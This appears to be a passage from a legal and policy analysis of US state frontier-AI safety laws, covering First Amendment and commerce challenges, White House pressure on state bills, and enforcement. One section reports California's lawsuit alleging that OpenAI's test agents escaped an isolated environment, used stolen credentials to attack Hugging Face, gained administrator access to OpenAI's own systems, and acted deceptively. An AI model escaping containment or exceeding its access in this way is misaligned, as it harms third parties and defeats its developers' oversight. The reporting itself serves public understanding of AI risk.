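In *Ross*, the justices disagreed about how much of this test to keep. Three, including Gorsuch, thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Two others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce, so the ban survived 5–4. The remaining four would have let the producers try to prove that the burden outweighed the benefits. Six justices therefore still accepted some form of balancing.

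A developer could argue that if California may require a safety framework, every other state may too, and that the national market would bear the cost of fifty such laws to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. The two existing laws make this hard to prove. A developer can write one framework that meets New York's slightly stricter wording and publish it for both states. If it reports every incident within New York's 72 hours, it will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. By contrast, the Illinois mudflap rule that the Supreme Court struck down required curved mudflaps while Arkansas required straight ones, so no truck could legally use the same pair in both states. The justices who declined to weigh pork prices against animal suffering are also unlikely to weigh the burden of paperwork against the risk of mass deaths.

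In 2024, business groups used the commerce argument, among others, to challenge two California climate disclosure laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The district court removed that argument from the case when it narrowed the challenge to a single free-speech claim, as Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains.

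### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is a greater danger to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because most of what they require is writing. A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, and the outcome often depends on how strictly a judge reviews it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three standards:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual standard when a law dictates what someone must say, the state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive.
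- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, the state may compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The last test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that possibility. For years afterwards, judges usually applied this lenient test to rules requiring businesses to disclose facts.

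That changed with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that a disclosure can be true and still too controversial for the lenient test. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have accepted this argument even when the dispute is scientific, as with cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate.

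In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court decided that these reports were not commercial speech and blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. It suggested that the state could still require a company to publish its existing moderation policies, but objected to making companies take positions on politically charged subjects that the state had chosen.

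### xAI's suit over training data

The first case to test these precedents on an AI disclosure law challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted work. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued.

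Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models on the market. xAI had argued that California aimed to influence what xAI's models produced by exposing biased data. Bernal answered that nothing in the statute showed that aim, and that the remarks about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill.

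Bernal reasoned that the Supreme Court had rarely used the *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny instead, though he seemed inclined to think the law would pass *Zauderer*. He said it "strains credulity" to claim that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had gathered evidence about how useful the summaries are.

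xAI also argued that AB 2013 was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal thought that the list of twelve topics probably gave developers enough guidance. The ten subjects listed in SB 53 would help California in the same way. The trade-secret argument is weaker against the frontier laws, because both let developers redact secrets from what they publish.

On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups. One of its lawyers, Ben Rashkovich, expects the judges to lean toward California, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. But a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies enough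 of an argument to tie up such laws in litigation. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal, and the court had published no decision ten days later, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### The climate ruling of November 2026

Nine days before xAI made that request, the Ninth Circuit decided the climate disclosure case, which bears more directly on SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, wrote SB 253, one of the two 2023 laws at issue (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from suppliers, customers and other outside sources (Scope 3). The second law, SB 261, required companies to publish reports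 on how climate change might harm their business.

The judges let California enforce the Scope 1 and 2 rules. These reports contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, and the majority compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But the court held that the Scope 3 and SB 261 requirements probably violated the First Amendment. Scope 3 figures concern other companies' conduct, often rest on estimates, and have too little to do with the reporting company's own business. SB 261 required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and public opinion, and to give their views on how a company ought to respond. The judges thought this forced companies to make subjective judgments on a contested political subject.

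The ruling was divided and preliminary, and either side could seek further review. While it stands, later Ninth Circuit panels must follow it, including the one that decides xAI's appeal. The Ninth Circuit has now classified several kinds of compulsory report. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America* (2025), for example, drugmakers challenged an Oregon law that required them to report information about their prices.

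| Case | What companies had to report | Commercial speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta*, 2024 | How they define and moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content | No | Blocked |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta*, 2024 | Risks that their online products expose children to harmful content | No | Blocked |
| Oregon drug pricing case, 2025 | Economic information about particular drugs | Yes | Drugmakers' earlier win reversed |
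| Climate case, 2026: Scope 1 and 2 | Emissions from their own operations and energy | Yes | In force |
| Climate case, 2026: Scope 3 | Emissions from suppliers, customers and other outside sources | No | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate case, 2026: SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change | No | Blocked |

### Safety frameworks

A frontier AI framework falls between a Scope 1 report and an SB 261 report. California can argue that it describes a company's own practices and that SB 53 lets each developer decide which risks are acceptable. Frontier developers were writing such documents before any law required them, so the duty resembles a requirement to publish an existing policy, which the judges in *X Corp.* seemed willing to allow. The information is also useful in the market, since a hospital that builds its software on a model has reason to care whether the developer can keep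 that model under control.

A challenger would focus on what a framework must contain. A developer must explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which involves predicting events that have never happened and judging how much risk people should tolerate. It must use the state's definition of catastrophic risk, even if it considers such risks imaginary. The subject is contested, since the leaked draft of Trump's order called these risks "purely speculative". The Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 because that law required similar predictions and value judgments within a state-prescribed framework.

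These objections make the framework duty the most exposed part of SB 53. California's best reply is that SB 53 requires developers to disclose what they do about hazards from their own products, which is closer to ordinary safety information than the disclosures SB 261 required about how changes in the outside world might affect a company. But in *NetChoice*, the same court blocked a law about risks from companies' own products because it required them to give opinions on what content might harm children. California would have to persuade judges that the danger of a model helping someone build a biological weapon is a more factual matter than harm to children from online content.

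If the judges applied strict scrutiny, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. The state would have more trouble showing that no less restrictive method would work. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for SB 53, because a developer could then weaken its framework without telling anyone. Direct regulation would interfere far more with developers' business, yet a law requiring them to meet a safety standard might be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that only requires them to describe their own standards.

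Even if a court struck down only the framework duty, California would lose the provision that lets it fine a large developer for breaking its own safety promises.

### Transparency reports and incident reports

The basic transparency report is much easier to defend. It contains facts about a product that people can buy, such as a model's release date and intended uses, and these are less sensitive than the training data summaries that Bernal allowed. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, and a challenger could compare these summaries with SB 261. California could answer that a summary of an assessment a company has already carried out is a fact, as is how far outside evaluators took part.

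Incident reports raise a different problem because the public never sees them. The Ninth Circuit treats disclosures as commercial speech largely because they inform potential buyers and investors, and a confidential report to a state office informs neither. Confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment issue, since the court in *NetChoice* applied strict scrutiny to reports that were also confidential.

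Even so, the duty to report incidents would probably survive. The reports are mostly plain accounts of what happened, with little ideological content, and the state has hardly any other way to find out that a model has escaped its developer's control. Governments have long required similar reports of workplace accidents and data breaches, and a ruling that forbade incident reports would endanger those requirements too.

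The quarterly summaries of risks from models used inside a company are more vulnerable. They are confidential, contain predictions about catastrophic risk, and may concern models that the developer never sells, so California could not easily describe them as information for customers. It would have to argue that a state needs to know about dangers on a developer's premises, just as it needs to know about dangers at a chemical plant.

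New York's act might fare better than California's. Appeals from New York's federal courts go to the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury, even though Vermont was trying to reduce pollution rather than correct misleading advertisements. A company choosing where to bring a speech challenge would therefore probably prefer California.

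### What federal law could they conflict with?

Congress has not set safety or disclosure rules for frontier developers, so there is little basis for a claim of conflict preemption. The business groups in the climate case could cite the Clean Air Act, but their preemption claim still dropped out when the district court narrowed the case. A developer challenging SB 53 would have to rely on less closely related federal laws, such as those protecting classified information. California and New York largely avoided a conflict with those protections by allowing redactions for national security.

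The administration's best argument might come from foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California disclosure law without relying on any federal statute. The law required insurers to publish details of policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The president had agreed with Germany and other countries to settle claims on these policies through a voluntary international commission, and the Court held that California's law interfered with this diplomacy. A Justice Department lawyer could similarly argue that AI is a contest with China, that the president has made American dominance a national policy, and that California is forcing companies to reveal information useful to China.

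This argument would probably fail because *Garamendi* depended on agreements with foreign governments, whereas the December 2025 order instructs American officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let President George W. Bush override state procedural rules by memorandum, even to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. A formal agreement with other countries on how developers report dangerous incidents would give the administration a much better case.

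### Colorado and equal protection

The Justice Department first went to court over a state AI law on 24 April 2026, when it asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. xAI had sued two weeks earlier over SB 24-205, the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that Trump had criticised in his order. The company made six claims, on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department filed its own complaint, which relied only on equal protection and used none of the arguments described above. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the complaint made no argument about interstate commerce, although the order had suggested one.

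The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts are very suspicious of any law that makes people treat others differently because of race. Colorado required developers to guard against unintended disparities, such as a hiring tool that rejects Black applicants more often even though nobody designed it to. The department argued that developers could comply only by adjusting results by race or sex, so the state was forcing them to discriminate. It also objected that Colorado exempted different treatment meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Colorado could have replied that federal employment law has long penalised some unintended disparities too.

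No court appears to have ruled on the theory. On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the judge approved both the intervention and the agreement within hours, Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The parties had told the court that legislators might soon replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado replaced it in May. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure to change the law, but the state was already reconsidering it.

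The equal-protection theory does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither law mentions race or sex, requires developers to prevent disparities, or affects how a model treats anyone. The law firm Akerman draws a similar contrast between Colorado's law and the Illinois one, which it compares to securities law because it makes companies disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them. A developer could object that the frontier laws treat companies differently based on compute and revenue, and so exempt an equally dangerous model just below the threshold. But courts uphold such economic distinctions if the legislature had any rational basis for them, and sparing small companies the paperwork is one.

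The federal government would also find it harder to take part in a suit over a frontier law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join private cases that allege a denial of equal protection because of race, sex, religion or national origin. It does not cover claims about free speech or interstate commerce. The Justice Department could ask a judge for permission to join a case based on those claims, or file its own suit, but states could question whether it may sue to defend companies' speech rights.

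### The task force's record

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Eleven months later, the department does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against any state AI law. Cooper and colleagues note that even the department's announcement of the Colorado intervention did not mention the task force. By contrast, the department sued four states after Trump's comparable order on climate policy.

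Its other known action was to support xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. In August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), it filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views without joining the case. Minnesota legislators had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban during the lawsuit, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

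In November the department set up another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*), not to challenge state laws.

### Why developers have not sued

xAI's choice of target suggests how little developers object to SB 53. AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect on the same day, 1 January 2026, and xAI challenged only AB 2013. A summary of training data may help competitors and give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits. A safety framework reveals much less of commercial value.

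Suing could also hurt a developer's public image. Anthropic supported SB 53, and a company that tells customers it takes catastrophic risk seriously would look foolish arguing that a duty to explain its precautions violates its rights. A developer that sues might also have to hand over internal records of how it tests its models to show that the burden was excessive. It could avoid some of this by letting a trade association sue, as companies did through the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in the climate case.

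A victory might also achieve little. If a court struck down the wording that the two states now share, which the industry had lobbied for, legislators could respond by regulating safety directly, the alternative that the Ninth Circuit recommended for emissions. Developers that want a national rule would rather get it from Congress, which can replace all the state laws at once. Meanwhile, xAI is funding litigation that could show how the Ninth Circuit treats AI disclosures, and its competitors will benefit from any broad ruling in xAI's favor.

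Waiting to sue makes an early injunction against SB 53 harder to get. The Minnesota judge counted it against xAI that it sued nearly three months after the ban became law, reasoning that a company facing serious and immediate harm would have sued sooner. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. A challenge to the RAISE Act before it takes effect in January would be more timely, although the final text has been public since March. A developer can also wait until a state tries to fine it, then raise the same constitutional arguments in its defence.

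## What states did in 2026

No court struck down a state AI law at the federal government's request in 2026, and the Commerce Department apparently never published its list of "onerous" laws. But White House officials helped stop or narrow frontier bills in at least three Republican states, mostly by writing to or calling legislators. Illinois had nonetheless enacted a frontier law by October. In November, New York opened registration under the RAISE Act, and California sued OpenAI under laws that long predate AI.

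### Utah and a one-sentence memo

Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53. Its sponsor, Republican representative Doug Fiefia, wanted frontier developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children, report incidents and stop punishing employees who raise safety concerns. A House committee backed the bill unanimously, according to Cabrera (2026) in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*. Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not affect how companies develop their models.

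The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs responded on 12 February with a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office said it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill" that goes against the administration's AI agenda. The memo gives no legal reason. Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that the memo went to Utah's Senate majority leader and that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source said they never told him what changes would make it acceptable.

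The House majority leader then moved to "circle" HB 286, that is, to set it aside without a vote. The bill never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about states writing rules that affect national security, and promised to keep studying the subject. He was happy to go ahead with another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. That bill would require the chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a person, and the House had passed it by late February.

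In a joint letter quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), some Republican state lawmakers said they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills on the risks at leading AI laboratories.

### Tennessee and Nebraska

Tennessee's SB 2171, sponsored by the Republican senator Ken Yager, would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue that had trained a model with 10^26 operations to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have required chatbot providers with at least $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users to publish child safety plans. Both groups would have had to report incidents to the state attorney general. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that the House version went through three committees with no votes against it.

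Industry lobbyists used the December 2025 order against the Tennessee bill. NetChoice, the trade association that had persuaded the Ninth Circuit to block California's law on risks to children online, wrote to Tennessee senators on 23 March. Bos (2026), in *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*, argued that safety plans are "compelled expressions of corporate policy and judgment" and called the bill exactly what the Commerce list was designed to flag. She also warned that Tennessee might have to defend the law against the Justice Department. She cited both threats even though the department had not sued any state over an AI law and Commerce had just missed its deadline for the list. Her letter also argued, less convincingly, that the bill would fall hardest on small Tennessee businesses, which its revenue thresholds would have exempted.

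On 7 April, after a phone call that morning, Yager told a Senate committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House," Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reports. He said it now regulated only chatbots, and no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer". MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* notes that two weeks earlier he had promoted the version that covered both chatbots and frontier developers.

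The bill's remaining duties followed SB 53's design. According to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), the bill would require large chatbot providers to publish and follow a child safety plan and to report incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $50,000 per violation. The House passed this version 94 to 0 on 16 April.

The bill still failed in the Senate. Senators had sent their own version back to committee the day before the House vote, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists it as dead on 24 April. The reason is unclear, since the White House had already got the cut it wanted. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, had told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text reflected its feedback. He also pointed out that developers could meet a comparable federal reporting standard instead, if Congress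 passed one, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*.

Tennessee did enact a different AI bill that spring, SB 1700. As introduced, it would have kept minors away from companion chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm. Legislators replaced its contents with a study of whether and how the state might regulate AI, which must consider federal preemption among other things. A second amendment removed the study's deadline. The amended bill became law on 27 May, according to Legilist's *SB 1700* (2026).

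In Nebraska, Republican senator Tanya Storer proposed transparency and risk management rules that, like Tennessee's, resembled California's and New York's. Axios reported that White House officials spoke to lawmakers there too, and that the bill also shrank to cover only chatbots.

These cases are better evidence of the administration's view of SB 53 than the December order is. The signed order dropped the leaked draft's attack on California's law, which left some doubt about whether officials still objected to transparency rules for frontier developers. In Tennessee, officials accepted duties to protect children but had the frontier duties removed. They opposed Utah's bill outright, even though it also covered children.

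### Missouri's $900 million

Missouri's bill, from Republican state senator Joe Nicola, had little in common with SB 53. It always placed responsibility for harm caused by an AI system on a person or organisation, either the company that built the system or whoever used it, and left courts to decide which. It also barred AI systems from legal personhood, so none could own property, run a company or marry.

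The main objection was the risk to broadband funding. Missouri had a BEAD allotment of about $1.7 billion and an approved plan to spend $814 million of it on networks, which left nearly $900 million. That is almost as much as California's estimated leftover, though Missouri is a far smaller state. During the Senate debate, Jamie Burger, a Republican from a rural district, read Trump's entire order aloud and asked Nicola to comment, according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). Nicola answered that "an executive order is not law". Another rural Republican, Jason Bean, said the bill was not worth risking the money. The bill stalled, and Nicola said the primary reason was uncertainty over the funds.

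No federal official had declared Missouri's bill onerous. NTIA had just postponed its guidance on the funding, and the AI condition existed only as an instruction in the order. Nicola pointed out that Texas had passed AI laws without losing any funding. But a senator from a district with poor internet access could not be sure Missouri would be treated the same way, and lost nothing by waiting a year to find out.

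Nicola then called Alex Meyer, who ran the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs. Meyer told him that the bill was too broad and that some of its penalties were "a bit steep" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP: White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*). Nicola was soon on his eleventh draft. When The Salem News reported on the bill later in April, he was rewriting the section on developers' liability to meet the White House's objections, but keeping a felony for sharing deepfakes.

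That month Missouri's House voted 145 to 3 for a separate bill on deepfakes, children's use of social media and companies that advertise AI as a therapist. Its supporters were watching what the federal government would do. Representative Melissa Schmidt said they would "yield to whatever we're asked to yield to", but wanted to get something basic into law.

### Florida and Virginia

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted a bill setting limits on AI, including protections for minors. Mitchell reported that in February White House officials contacted Daniel Perez, the speaker of the state House, and his staff about opposing it. By April MultiState counted Florida among the states where bills had stalled or changed under federal pressure.

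Virginia shows that the broadband threat could also work where Democrats control the legislature. A committee postponed until the following year a bill to restrict companion chatbots whose conversations had led to self-harm, and a similar bill limited to minors also stalled. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) attributes the delay to the order. Both bills arguably concerned child safety, but the order's exemption for that subject did not cover broadband money.

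| State | What the bill required | Federal pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Safety and child-protection plans from frontier developers | Memo to a Senate leader, calls to the sponsor | No final House vote |
| Tennessee | Safety plans from frontier developers, child safety plans from chatbot providers | Call to the sponsor | Cut to chatbots, then died in the Senate |
| Nebraska | Transparency and risk management | Talks with lawmakers | Cut to chatbots |
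| Missouri | Human or corporate liability for harm caused by AI | Fear of losing $900 million, then talks with the sponsor | Stalled in the Senate in April, then softened for developers |
| Florida | Limits on AI, including protections for minors | Contact with the House speaker | Stalled or weakened |
| Virginia | Restrictions on companion chatbots | Fear of losing broadband money | Put off or stalled |

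### How much the pressure explains

Tennessee offers the best evidence that federal pressure changed what a state did, because the sponsor said so publicly the day he amended the bill. In Utah the evidence is mostly timing. HB 286 had unanimous committee support before the memo and no floor vote after it, although the speaker presented his decision as a judgment about national security. In Missouri the sponsor blamed the broadband money, but some opponents had other reasons too. Burger doubted that one state could regulate a technology that people could reach by driving 20 miles to Illinois, and another Republican thought the bill regulated for the sake of it. Most bills in any legislature fail, so a few of these would probably have failed without federal pressure.

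The method hurt the administration politically, because it needed Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri to pass a national law. A person involved in the Tennessee bill told Mitchell that intervening there had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation". The method also depended on legislators who wanted to stay on good terms with a Republican president or who represented places short of broadband. Nothing similar seems to have happened in Sacramento or Albany, where a White House memo against a bill would more likely have helped the bill than hurt it.

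Federal pressure left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place but kept more conservative states from adopting similar laws. This affects the two laws indirectly, through Congress. Senators from Utah or Tennessee would otherwise have had a law of their own to defend, and frontier regulation is now easier to describe as a project of Democratic states.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went ahead with SB 315 despite the federal drive to override state laws. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, at the same time as the RAISE Act, and its requirements for publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents are similar to those in SB 53. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes one large addition, independent audits of whether developers comply.

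California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements during negotiations. Without audits, a state mostly has to take a developer's word that it follows its own framework, unless an employee complains or something goes visibly wrong. An auditor can find that a developer isn't following its framework before this causes an incident. Illinois has restored the audit requirement that companies had twice managed to avoid. Since a developer's safety practices are much the same everywhere, California and New York could also learn a good deal from an Illinois audit if they could see it.

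An audit requirement also changes the legal arguments slightly. A developer can write one framework for three states, but it must now hire an auditor because of one of them, which gives it a more concrete burden to cite under the dormant Commerce Clause. But the requirement regulates what a company does as well as what it says, so a challenge based only on compelled speech would probably not defeat all of it.

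Support for this kind of law now extends beyond the left. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warned in 2025 about badly designed state laws. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), AEI's John Bailey compared all three statutes and concluded that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Putting the older laws to work

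SB 53 has been in force since January. Developers' frameworks are public, but the law's first year is hard to judge because incident reports are confidential and California's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have fined any developer under the act, but his office said in the autumn that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

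On 10 November, New York opened an online portal where large frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), runs the portal. Chip Dispatch reported that a spokesperson would not specify how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

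Governor Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, with $55 million in donations and state capital funding. It will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. This could matter more than the fines, because the frameworks are of little use unless reviewers can judge them, and few civil servants can tell whether a laboratory's test for dangerous abilities is a good one.

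Hochul has acted as if federal retaliation does not worry her. In October she signed another AI law, which restricts manipulative chatbots for minors starting in June 2027. At the portal's launch she mocked technology executives for telling the public that any damage is worthwhile "as long as we win the race to the AI cliff".

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in the largest enforcement action by a state against a frontier developer. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents that could act on a computer by themselves. Hundreds of these agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,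 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew these models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also lists similar attacks discovered later, including one on a foreign government's health databases and another in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests.

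OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI misled people by promising careful monitoring and secure test environments. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that endangers or obstructs the community, traditionally a polluting factory or a blocked road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models is such a danger because any computer connected to the internet could be the next target. He wants a judge to make the company change its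 practices, give up the profits from them and pay penalties.

The complaint does not appear to include a claim under SB 53. Its caption cites only the two general laws, and its introduction does not mention the act. Bonta does accuse OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and making misleading statements about safety, which are close to the two kinds of conduct SB 53 lets him fine. But to use the act, he would have to prove that the models had passed the compute threshold and that the risk was catastrophic as the act defines it. The Unfair Competition Law requires proof of neither. Because that law treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful practice, Bonta might still rely on SB 53 indirectly if he finds evidence that OpenAI violated it.

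A serious weakness of the general laws is that they apply after something has gone wrong and do not require a developer to tell the state anything beforehand. In this case, Bonta had to open an investigation and serve subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI answered with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". If SB 53 had required reports of every serious escape, the state would have had much of this information without needing subpoenas.

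### Would a federal ban stop such suits?

Florida had taken the same route as California in June. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users, with claims including negligence, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer protection statute, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. White House officials could ask Florida's speaker to oppose an AI bill, but the attorney general didn't need the legislature's help to sue under existing law.

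Congress would also find it harder to block these suits than to block SB 53. The 2025 House moratorium targeted state laws that regulate AI, whereas consumer protection and nuisance law apply to every business. The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March would also preserve some generally applicable laws, such as consumer fraud statutes, as Bos acknowledged in the NetChoice letter.

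OpenAI would still have arguments under a federal ban. Bonta wants a court to change how the company tests its models, and the same framework says states should not regulate AI development. Under the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, a company could have called such an order an "undue or disproportionate burden". A federal rule can also defeat claims under general laws, as it did in *Geier*, where a negligence claim failed. If a federal agency deliberately let developers choose how to contain their models during tests, OpenAI could cite *Geier* against a nuisance claim.

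The deception claim is more likely to survive federal preemption. A state can punish a company for lying about its precautions without dictating what those precautions are, so the claim would be hard to describe as AI regulation and unlikely to conflict with a federal safety rule.

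## The case for one national rule and the evidence on conflicting state laws

The federal drive against state AI laws rests on the claim that they conflict with one another and that the country needs a single rule. When the House voted for the moratorium in May 2025, nobody could check whether frontier laws conflicted, because no state had one. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar enough to compare duty by duty.

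### The argument for a single rule

Congress has generally preempted state technology laws for three reasons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank: to keep conflicting laws from splitting up a national industry, to stop an outlier state from setting policy for everyone else, and to use federal expertise, especially on national security. Supporters of a national AI rule cite all three.

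Critics of differing state AI laws complain that they split a single market, since developers sell the same models in every state. In January 2026 a coalition of organisations warned Congress of "growing regulatory fragmentation" in a letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). It asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it developed "a durable national framework". Until Congress finished, the single national standard would mostly be the absence of AI-specific law.

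Fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most, because a large developer can spread its legal costs over far more customers. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), warned that a patchwork of laws would draw resources away from safety work, particularly at start-ups. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, takes its examples from chatbot rules. Washington State requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. A Georgia measure also covers chatbots embedded in other companies' platforms. A start-up that sells one chatbot nationwide has to work out which of these rules apply to it.

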